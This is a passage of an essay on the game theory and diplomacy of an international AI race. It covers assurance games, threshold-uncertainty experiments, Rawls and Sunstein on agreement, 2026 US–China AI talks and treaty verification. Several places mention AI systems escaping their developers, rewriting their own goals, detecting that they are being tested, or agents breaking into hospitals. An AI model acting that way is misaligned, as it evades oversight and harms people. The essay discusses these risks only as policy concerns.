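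That is true, but the answer also depends on how much worse it is for a state to be the only one that holds back. The table shows how sure each of the two selfish states in the example must be that its rival will hold back. In the last column, a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, which is what Katzke and Futerman assume for a state that acts to survive.

| Probability of catastrophe | Rival's win valued at −5 | Rival's win valued at −100 |
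|---|---|---|
| 6% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 91% |
| 20% | 27% | 73% |
| 50% | 7% | 36% |

Fear of losing never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that races against a restrained rival doesn't lose to it. The dividing line between the two games therefore stays at 5.5 percent in both columns. But a state that dreads its rival's victory needs much better evidence before holding back makes sense. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race would probably bring war, which would make racing nearly as bad as losing and lower the figures again. The likelihood of war depends partly on whether a nuclear power would attack another to stop an AI project, which is far from certain.

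### Unequal rivals and partial victories

The two selfish states are equally strong, and the winner takes a fixed prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a race in which one state can be ahead, the winner's advantage can be large or small, and nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The harm from a catastrophe is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

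They find four possible situations, or "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, the states face an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, each state holds back whatever the other does. In Subversion, the leading state holds back but the lagging state races.

For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas imply that both will race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they need to trust each other to hold back, and above that they can hold back without trust. A smaller gap between winning and losing makes restraint easier. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because racing then gives a smaller edge.

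These figures would put the two selfish states in Safe Harmony, since for them catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. But in the earlier calculation, racing is still the better reply to a racer, even at a risk of 15 percent. The results differ because "pausing" means different things in the two cases. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18 percent chance of building superintelligence first, and it would build it safely, so pausing makes catastrophe less likely even if the rival races. This describes a slow, careful programme better than a moratorium. A state that had stopped completely could not win, and its restraint would not make the rival's AI any safer.

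Subversion is a worry if one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both states behave the same way, the other state can raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses. It will do so unless catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. The leader, however, prefers to hold back, whatever its rival does, once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. Between these two thresholds, the leader pauses and its rival races. A leading state might therefore find it easier to decide to stop than to persuade the state behind it to stop.

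Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's Bletchley Park summit later that year, and the AI safety institutes that governments then set up. This shows that concern has grown, but restraint depends on how the danger compares with the benefits of winning the race, and governments may have come to value those benefits more as well. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the same model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think racing is worth it.

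Money also matters before anyone is close to superintelligence. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and that a country at the baseline pace has a 20 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Those 30 percentage points are worth 24, because coming first is worth 80 more than coming second. If the shared harm from the danger is more than 24, the countries can hold to the baseline pace. Otherwise they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

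In the next version of the model, the countries also earn something in each round until the breakthrough comes. These earnings matter a lot if the breakthrough is unlikely in any given round. If the safer pace earns them more during this period, they have more reason to show restraint. But at present, companies probably earn more by releasing stronger AI models sooner, which gives even a firm that expects no breakthrough for years a reason to race.

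### When only one side sees the danger

All these models assume that the two sides agree about the risk. Suppose instead that one state thinks *p* is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 10. The first will race whatever the other does, since it expects 7.8 from racing alone and only 4 from joint restraint. The second would hold back if its rival did, but once it realises that the rival will race, it does better to race too. It then expects −7.75 instead of the 4 it would expect from joint restraint, and it believes the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

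The state that is more optimistic about the risk decides the outcome, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Even two states that both put the risk at 10 percent will race if each thinks the other puts it at 2 percent. Survival can be a basis for agreement only if each state believes in the danger and knows that its rival does too.

Expert opinion doesn't settle whether the risk is above or below the line. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, just below the line in the example, but that between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome about as bad. Company leaders are no more precise. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have given figures of 10 percent or more, Altman has said the risk is "not zero", and Hassabis has called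 it probably non-negligible. The 5.5 percent line is no more certain, because it comes from made-up payoffs. If leaders valued joint restraint at 8 instead of 4, the line would fall to 1.8 percent.

Officials may also not take the danger seriously enough to estimate it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to be tempted to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. They point out that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence at least won't start a war to stop a rival from building it. But such a government won't give up anything to prevent superintelligence either.

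They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They think American companies and commentators have largely created that story, some sincerely and others perhaps to win favourable policies. If this view is right, the United States could be racing against a rival that would prefer to hold back. That could provoke China into racing too, and each side would then have good evidence that the other was racing.

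### Leaders with something to gain

People make a state's decisions, and a leader's payoffs can differ from the country's. Suppose a leader values victory at 60 rather than 10, expecting it to bring power for life and cures for the diseases of old age. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 60 − 160*p*, and the leader will race at any risk below 35 percent. One commenter on the August post thought life extension in particular could tempt an individual this way, since an ageing ruler will die fairly soon anyway. The author replied that government leaders don't seem to be thinking about it, though the heads of AI companies might be.

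Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power has a similar weakness. It gives American citizens a reason to oppose a race, but the prospect of such power could attract the few people who expect to end up in control. However, a dictator has more to lose than most people from an AI takeover, because the AI would probably seize the dictator's power first.

More ordinary incentives also favour racing. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces an election every four years may care more about growth this year than about a disaster that might happen under a successor. Company heads have investors to satisfy. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), Hinton describes companies as focused on short-term profits rather than on where the technology is going. These leaders could race without wanting humanity to die, if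 they give its survival a little less weight than their citizens or customers would.

Leaders have also accepted enormous risks without such private gain. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). A government willing to run that risk over missiles in Cuba might not be deterred by a 10 percent risk from AI, though Kennedy may have thought that backing down would make a later war more likely.

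Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. But in the example, even a leader who thinks a rival's victory is twice as bad as extinction would choose joint restraint once *p* is above 5.5 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, that leader would need to be about 95 percent sure that the rival would also hold back. Inspections can help provide that assurance, but a leader who wants to win badly enough to race even when the rival has certainly stopped would need a different inducement, such as a share of the gains from AI or a credible threat of sabotage.

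Bostrom's apocalyptic residual has no stake in an agreement based on self-preservation, so others would have to keep the technology away from them.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

People who agree about the stakes and pursue their own interests can still fail to protect themselves if they don't know where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed this in an experiment with 400 students in Germany, described in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*.

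The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to every member. If the pool ended up with fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before playing, the students proposed group targets and pledged individual contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

If everyone bought 15 chips, the group exactly reached the target. A member who then bought only 14 would save €1 but lose more than €15, so nobody had a selfish reason to cheat. Eight of ten groups succeeded, and in each of the other two, a single member bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce the number of groups that succeeded. When the students knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached the target.

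Barrett and Dannenberg then hid the threshold. They drew it at random after everyone had paid, with every number from 100 to 200 chips equally likely. Once the cheap chips had taken a group to 100, each further chip cost €1 and lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction was worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group. The players were now in a prisoner's dilemma. Each could expect to lose money on a €1 chip, even though they would all have been better off buying every chip than buying none.

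Of the 20 groups with a hidden threshold, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun. On average, the 20 groups proposed targets of more than 165 chips but bought fewer than 80. Nearly all the students had kept their pledges when they knew the threshold, but when they didn't, about four in five bought less than they had pledged.

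The danger from AI looks more like the second version. Nobody knows at what level of ability people would lose control of an AI, and many developers think that the next model, at least, will be safe. If the two selfish states each value catastrophe at −100, one more percentage point of risk lowers each state's expected payoff by about 1. A state that expects to gain 1.5 from a slightly stronger model will train it, even though the extra risk lowers the two states' combined payoff by about 2. Its rival can reason the same way about the next step. Both states could want to survive and agree about the risk of every step, yet still keep raising the risk of catastrophe.

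A treaty can set its own limit, such as a fixed amount of computation. But the students could also propose a target, and doing so didn't make them pay for it. They faced no penalty for falling short, and Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators add one, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out. States also have advantages over the students, who chose only once and learned what the others had done too late to respond.

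Narrowing the uncertainty could also help. By the experiment's arithmetic, a selfish player would pay for the last chip if the possible thresholds covered a range of less than about 16 chips instead of 100, because each chip would then remove more than 6 percentage points of risk. Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to it. Groups succeeded when uncertainty was small and failed when it was large. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and concludes that even a vague threshold is better than none.

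Rival governments negotiating over AI would gain more from tests showing which abilities an AI needs to escape its developers, and how close current models are to having them, than from safety research on how many people a loss of control would kill. They could leave open whether the toll would be one billion or eight.

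## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Two governments that fear the same catastrophe have the same reason to sign an agreement. They could also sign for different reasons, like the religious and secular states that stopped at the same limit. Agreements made for different reasons are common in law and politics, though scholars disagree about how well they last.

### Rawls and Sunstein

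In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens of a democracy can live under the same political principles when they follow different religions and philosophies. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which every citizen accepts the principles as morally right but supports them with reasons from his or her own outlook. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks God wants people to come to him freely, and an atheist might support it because he thinks people should run their own lives.

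Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a settlement that each side keeps only because it serves its interests at the current balance of power. His examples included a treaty between states with opposing interests and toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both faiths held that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win. In an overlapping consensus, the stronger side would keep tolerating the weaker one even if it no longer had to.

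In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how judges with incompatible theories of law often agree on who should win a case. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Similarly, people who want to protect an endangered species may believe that nature has value in itself, that ecosystems need the species, or that it might yield a medicine. When people can't agree on a principle, Sunstein suggests that they try to agree on something more specific. The losing side then gives up less, because a ruling about one species doesn't commit them to anyone's theory of nature.

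Rawls's distinction concerns why the parties keep an agreement, and Sunstein's idea concerns how much they had to agree on to make it. An incompletely theorized agreement can therefore be a modus vivendi or something deeper. If two states set a limit on computation without discussing their reasons, the text of the agreement would be the same whether both think the limit is right or both are waiting for a chance to break it.

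Sunstein also noticed the opposite pattern, especially in constitutions. People agree on an abstraction such as equality or free speech but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. He called these agreements incompletely specified. They are easy to confuse with incompletely theorized agreements because both leave something out, but the parties know what to do only if they have agreed on specifics.

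### The rights without the why

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting a declaration of human rights, the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, asked thinkers from many countries what such rights could be based on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, later described a meeting where someone was amazed that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain thought that people with such opposed ideologies could agree on practical conclusions but would never find a common justification for them.

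Drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights raised the same difficulty. Brazil wanted the first article to say that human beings are created in the image of God. China's delegate, P. C. Chang, argued for leaving God out so that believers and unbelievers could each base the rights on their own beliefs. The final text mentions neither God nor nature as the source of rights. In December 1948, 48 countries voted for the declaration and none against. Eight abstained: Saudi Arabia, South Africa, the Soviet Union and five other communist states.

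But the Declaration was not binding. The UN didn't turn the list into treaties until 1966, and they took another ten years to come into force. By then countries were disagreeing again, this time about which rights mattered most, and the UN had split the rights into one covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first and China only the second. They could accept the same list in part because it didn't require them to rank the rights on it.

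### Applying the idea to AI

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi (who later led the World Internet Conference report) and three colleagues argued for cooperation that needed much less consensus. They thought countries don't have to agree about every use of AI. Cultures may weigh the trade-offs in medical AI differently, for example, so each region could have its own rules. Common rules matter more, they argued, for military systems that could escalate a conflict faster than people can follow, and for AI that one region builds and another uses. Even in these cases, they thought countries can sometimes agree on practical steps while disagreeing about abstract values.

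They also argued that much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstanding. By 2020, China's government had banned more than 100 apps for violating privacy, yet Westerners often assume that China cares little about it. China's social credit system was a collection of separate schemes, but many Westerners imagine that it gives each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens a single score. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as the whole West and overlook Europe's different privacy laws.

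Clearing up such mistakes should help, but some mistrust is based on an accurate understanding of the other side, and better translations won't remove the underlying conflict. For example, American officials openly say that Washington wants to stay ahead of China in AI, so Chinese officials who believe this are right.

In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about harms that AI already causes and others about future catastrophes. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies while keeping their separate reasons. Both might support a law requiring outsiders to test new models, for instance, since the tests could check whether a model is biased in hiring and whether it helps people make weapons. The groups would probably disagree again if the testers had time for only one of these checks.

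In October 2025, people with even less in common signed a short statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice could both sign it even though they would hardly agree on what a good society looks like.

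The statement is more specific than "AI for good" because it calls for nobody to build superintelligence until certain conditions are met. But most signatories were not building superintelligence, so they gave up little by signing. They may also disagree about when the conditions have been met. A computer scientist might accept a proof of safety that Bannon's followers would reject because they distrusted the scientists.

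### Research that rivals can share

Governments can also start with safety research, which doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at why rivals have worked together on sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. It did so out of self-interest, because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed Americans. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

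Sharing AI safety research between rivals has several risks. It could make everyone's AI more capable, including systems neither side wants to exist, or help a lagging rival catch up. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and also made models much more useful. Testing whether a model can help make biological weapons could reveal what each side knows about making them. If two rivals build computer systems together, one of them could hide a back door in them.

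Bucknall and colleagues conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals: methods for verifying what others do with AI, and shared protocols. This makes sense because rivals can, for example, write a common procedure for reporting accidents without showing each other their models. American and Chinese scientists already have some practice working together. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

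In the Singapore Consensus of 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on priorities for safety research without discussing values. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. They want, for example, tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and tools for tracing the origin of harmful open-weight models. They describe the document as a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, and say that sharing much of the research would put the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage.

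That last point also limits what the document can achieve. Its contributors note that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods but need stronger incentives to use them. A company that neglects known precautions to get ahead of its rivals won't necessarily adopt better ones just because its scientists helped choose the research topics.

### The United States and China in 2026

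The most important test of agreement without shared reasons is the relationship between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November agreed that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for about two years. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in May 2026 and agreed to start new talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

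The two sides didn't even agree on why they were talking. American officials wanted to manage the risks of increasingly powerful models. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was winning.

The AI talks began in September, led by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. They held a first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to China's Commerce Ministry, as reported in the state newspaper Global Times (*China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). At the end of that week, after Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

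*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference is harmless in a text that only sets up talks, but it could cause trouble in one that restricted superintelligence, because American officials now use the word to cover every chatbot.

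The two accounts differ more on substance:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Outcome of the Shenzhen meeting | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Closer communication on safety risks, and AI always under human control |
| Global rules | Against any "globalist regulation" | The United Nations as the main channel |

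Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that, two days after the announcement, China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an important pathway towards AI for good and part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. So China had both diplomatic and AI-related reasons for talking.

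"Our interests will not always coincide," Bessent said in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He presented the dialogue as a way to guard against common risks and avoid misunderstandings, and didn't claim that the two sides shared values or would come to share them.

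Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. But Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese record of the meeting, the countries should communicate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

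The Americans described a more ambitious agreement, but only in spoken remarks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same day, Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese record refers to human control of AI, which could include military AI, so it neither contradicts nor confirms what Bessent said.

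Little seems to have come of the dialogue since then. The next session was due by the end of November, but Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry complained about the computing restrictions and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reports. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

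Military officials have also kept talking. They held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and another on avoiding accidents at sea while their leaders were in Shenzhen. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents had gone slowly, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

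The two governments have therefore agreed on some things without sharing values or even describing what they are doing in the same way. This is weak evidence that coordination doesn't need shared values, because neither government has had to stop or slow any AI project. It is still unclear whether such an agreement could hold when it requires them to give something up.

### The objection that such agreements are vague

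Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to follow, while the second might exclude everything short of a large attack, depending on who decides what is major.

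It is also unclear what human involvement means. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Even confirming every strike might not mean much, since an officer who had to approve 120 machine-chosen targets an hour would have 30 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless the limits are clear. Liao also said that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep each human check short.

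In Sunstein's terms, this agreement is incompletely specified. Both parties accept the principle of "human control", and either could probably defend whatever it does as consistent with it. The same is true of the "strategic stability" they agreed to pursue in May, which they define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Vagueness can also cause quarrels. If one side sent out a swarm of drones after a general had approved the mission, it might think it had kept its word, while the other side disagreed.

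TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The parties first have to decide what to monitor. They could do that without discussing their values, by following Sunstein's advice and agreeing on particular cases.

The incident channel is a good place to start, because experts have already suggested cases. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September which incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.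 At a forum in Hong Kong, the Chinese AI expert Gong Ke called on the two countries to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that each government would alert the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI agent from its territory had broken into a hospital, bank or power station in the other country. American officials might want the rule to protect citizens, and Chinese officials to preserve social stability, but both could apply it in the same way. Each side could also notice at least some violations without inspections, because it would know that its own hospital had been attacked, though it might not know for some time where the attack came from.

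Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The leaders could decide when to use the hotline, and in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 they used it to keep their fleets from misreading each other. An AI incident is more likely to begin inside a company, which may not tell its own government. Triolo therefore thinks each country would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Both countries could pass such a domestic law without trusting each other.

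A vague agreement may still be better than none if it leads to a specific one. Binding covenants followed the Universal Declaration, but only after 18 years. Bessent's military pledge followed the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons and is broader but less precise, since it doesn't name the weapons it covers.

### The objection that they won't last

Even a precise rule can fail if the parties keep it only while it suits them. Rawls thought that a mere modus vivendi lasts only while neither side would gain by breaking it. The arrangement between the United States and China fits this description, and it even depends on particular people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office, and the new Congress that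 meets in January may press for stricter chip controls.

The two sides also want different balances of power. Amodei and others would feel safer slowing down if the American lead were larger. When Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people in Washington how large it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian infers in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that for many of them the answer is "the larger, the better". China has no reason to help the United States widen its lead, and Chinese officials may see every new restriction as proof that safety is an excuse for holding them back.

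If that happens, the American effort to make restraint comfortable could make an agreement with China less likely. For this reason, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a September opinion column in The Korea Times, recommends keeping AI safety separate from the economic contest. The governments instead set up the AI dialogue within their trade talks and gave it to the same two officials, so a collapse in one could easily damage the other.

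A change in the estimated danger can also end a modus vivendi, even if the balance of power stays the same. The two selfish states described earlier had reason to respect a joint limit when the risk of catastrophe was 10 percent, but not when it was 2 percent. If one of them discovered a method that it thought cut the risk to 2 percent, it would want to leave the agreement. Leaving would be fine if the method worked, since the limit would have served its purpose, but disastrous if the state were wrong.

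How serious Rawls's worry is depends on what an agreement demands. A country that pulls far ahead in AI still wants to know if a rival's AI agent has escaped, so it has little reason to stop exchanging warnings. The US-Soviet hotline set up in 1963 survived every later crisis of the Cold War, though the two sides never came to share the same values. The worry is much more serious for a ban on superintelligence, because a party that thought it could build one safely might gain enormously by leaving. Such agreements would be much safer if the parties also thought the rule was right.

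Rawls thought that a modus vivendi, which people keep out of self-interest, could become an agreement they keep on principle. People may accept a rule at first only because they are tired of fighting, then find that it works and adjust their beliefs to fit it. He thought religious toleration became a principle in Europe in roughly this way. That change took generations, though, and AI developers are working on a schedule of months, so an agreement on AI would probably have to survive its first few years on self-interest alone.

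There are some signs that Chinese officials worry about the same dangers as Western researchers. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the warning may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing AI development.

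At the Hong Kong forum, leading Chinese experts rejected the recent calls from Amodei and Altman to slow AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". But he also thought restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei wants a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. These rules differ, but a limit on AI that changes itself without human approval might satisfy both men, even though they disagree about whether AI as a whole should slow down.

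Companies might be harder to satisfy. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Depending on where the governments set the limit, Zhipu might have to give up something it is already trying to build.

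## Verification and enforcement between parties that distrust each other

If Zhipu did have to stop, American officials wouldn't take China's word that it had. They could worry less if the Chinese side were likely to lose more than it gained by cheating. Institutions can make that happen without changing anyone's values, by making cheating easier to detect and setting the penalties in advance.

### When cheating doesn't pay

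In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gets 3 if both states hold back, 4 if it races alone and 2 if both race. Suppose that the two states play it every year with no fixed end, and each holds back until it catches the other racing, after which both race for good. A state that cheats gains 1 this year. If the other state catches it, it loses 1 in every later year. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

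*g* ≤ *q* × *L* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Here *g* is the gain from cheating once, *q* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the yearly loss afterwards, and *δ* is how much next year matters compared with this year. The last term adds up all the later years. If next year matters 90 percent as much as this one, the term is 9. With *g* and *L* both equal to 1, a state should keep its promise if *q* is at least 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. A leader who expects to lose office soon may care less about the future. If next year matters only 60 percent as much, the term falls to 1.5, and *q* has to be at least 67 percent.

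So even quite poor inspections can work if the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time and gain little from one act of cheating. But cheating to build superintelligence might gain them a great deal. If cheating brought in 10 instead of 1, even certain detection would not deter the more patient state, because its later losses would add up to only 9. A state that controlled a superintelligence might not suffer any later losses.

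Inspectors have to catch an AI project before it succeeds, which is harder if the project is short. If they had a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret project each month, they would have a 93 percent chance of catching a one-year project before it finished, but only a 49 percent chance of catching a three-month project.

Punishing a violation by racing permanently is also reckless, because a single false alarm would end the agreement. If inspectors wrongly reported a violation in 5 percent of years, the agreement would last about 20 years on average even if nobody ever cheated.

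In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described many communities that had kept common rules for centuries. They shared pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals, and no outside government ran these for them. In the arrangements that lasted, the users watched one another or hired monitors who answered to them. Someone who broke a rule usually received a small penalty at first and a larger one for serious or repeated offences.

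Ostrom's examples include Törbel, a Swiss village where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it kept half of the fines, which gave him a good reason to look for violations. In parts of Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, and the farmer whose turn came next waited there to make sure the one before him stopped on time.

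A small fine lets somebody who cheated in a bad year return to following the rules, and it shows everybody else that cheating gets caught. Ostrom thought this mattered because people keep such rules only while they believe that most others do, much like the conditional cooperators in Zurich. But the villagers she studied also shared local norms and expected their grandchildren to be neighbours, unlike the American and Chinese governments. Violations also did limited harm, since a village can survive a few extra cows on its pasture. Graduated penalties would suit a country that failed to declare a shipment of chips, but they would be useless against one that had already built a deadly AI.

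### What three treaties show

The United States and the Soviet Union were ideological enemies, and what they agreed to limit depended heavily on what they could check. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Telling a small underground test from an earthquake could require an on-site inspection, and the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while Moscow would accept no more than three. In 1972 they limited missile launchers and missile defences, which satellites could see, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them.

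In 1983 American satellites exposed a serious Soviet violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. They spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. By then the two sides had also accepted inspections. Under a 1987 treaty they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country for 13 years.

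Gardels credits the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met from 1957, with influencing several arms treaties. The AI scientists who met in Venice think trusted verification methods made such commitments possible. However, verification didn't make the treaties permanent. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, the second time after accusing Russia of cheating. The last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

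The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Any country could have benefited from the phase-out while leaving others to pay for it, so the treaty banned members from trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. As more countries joined, outsiders lost more customers and suppliers. From 1990, rich members also paid for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

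It was an unusually easy case, since industry was finding substitutes and the United States expected the benefits to exceed its own costs. But other evidence also supports such measures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include ways to enforce them.

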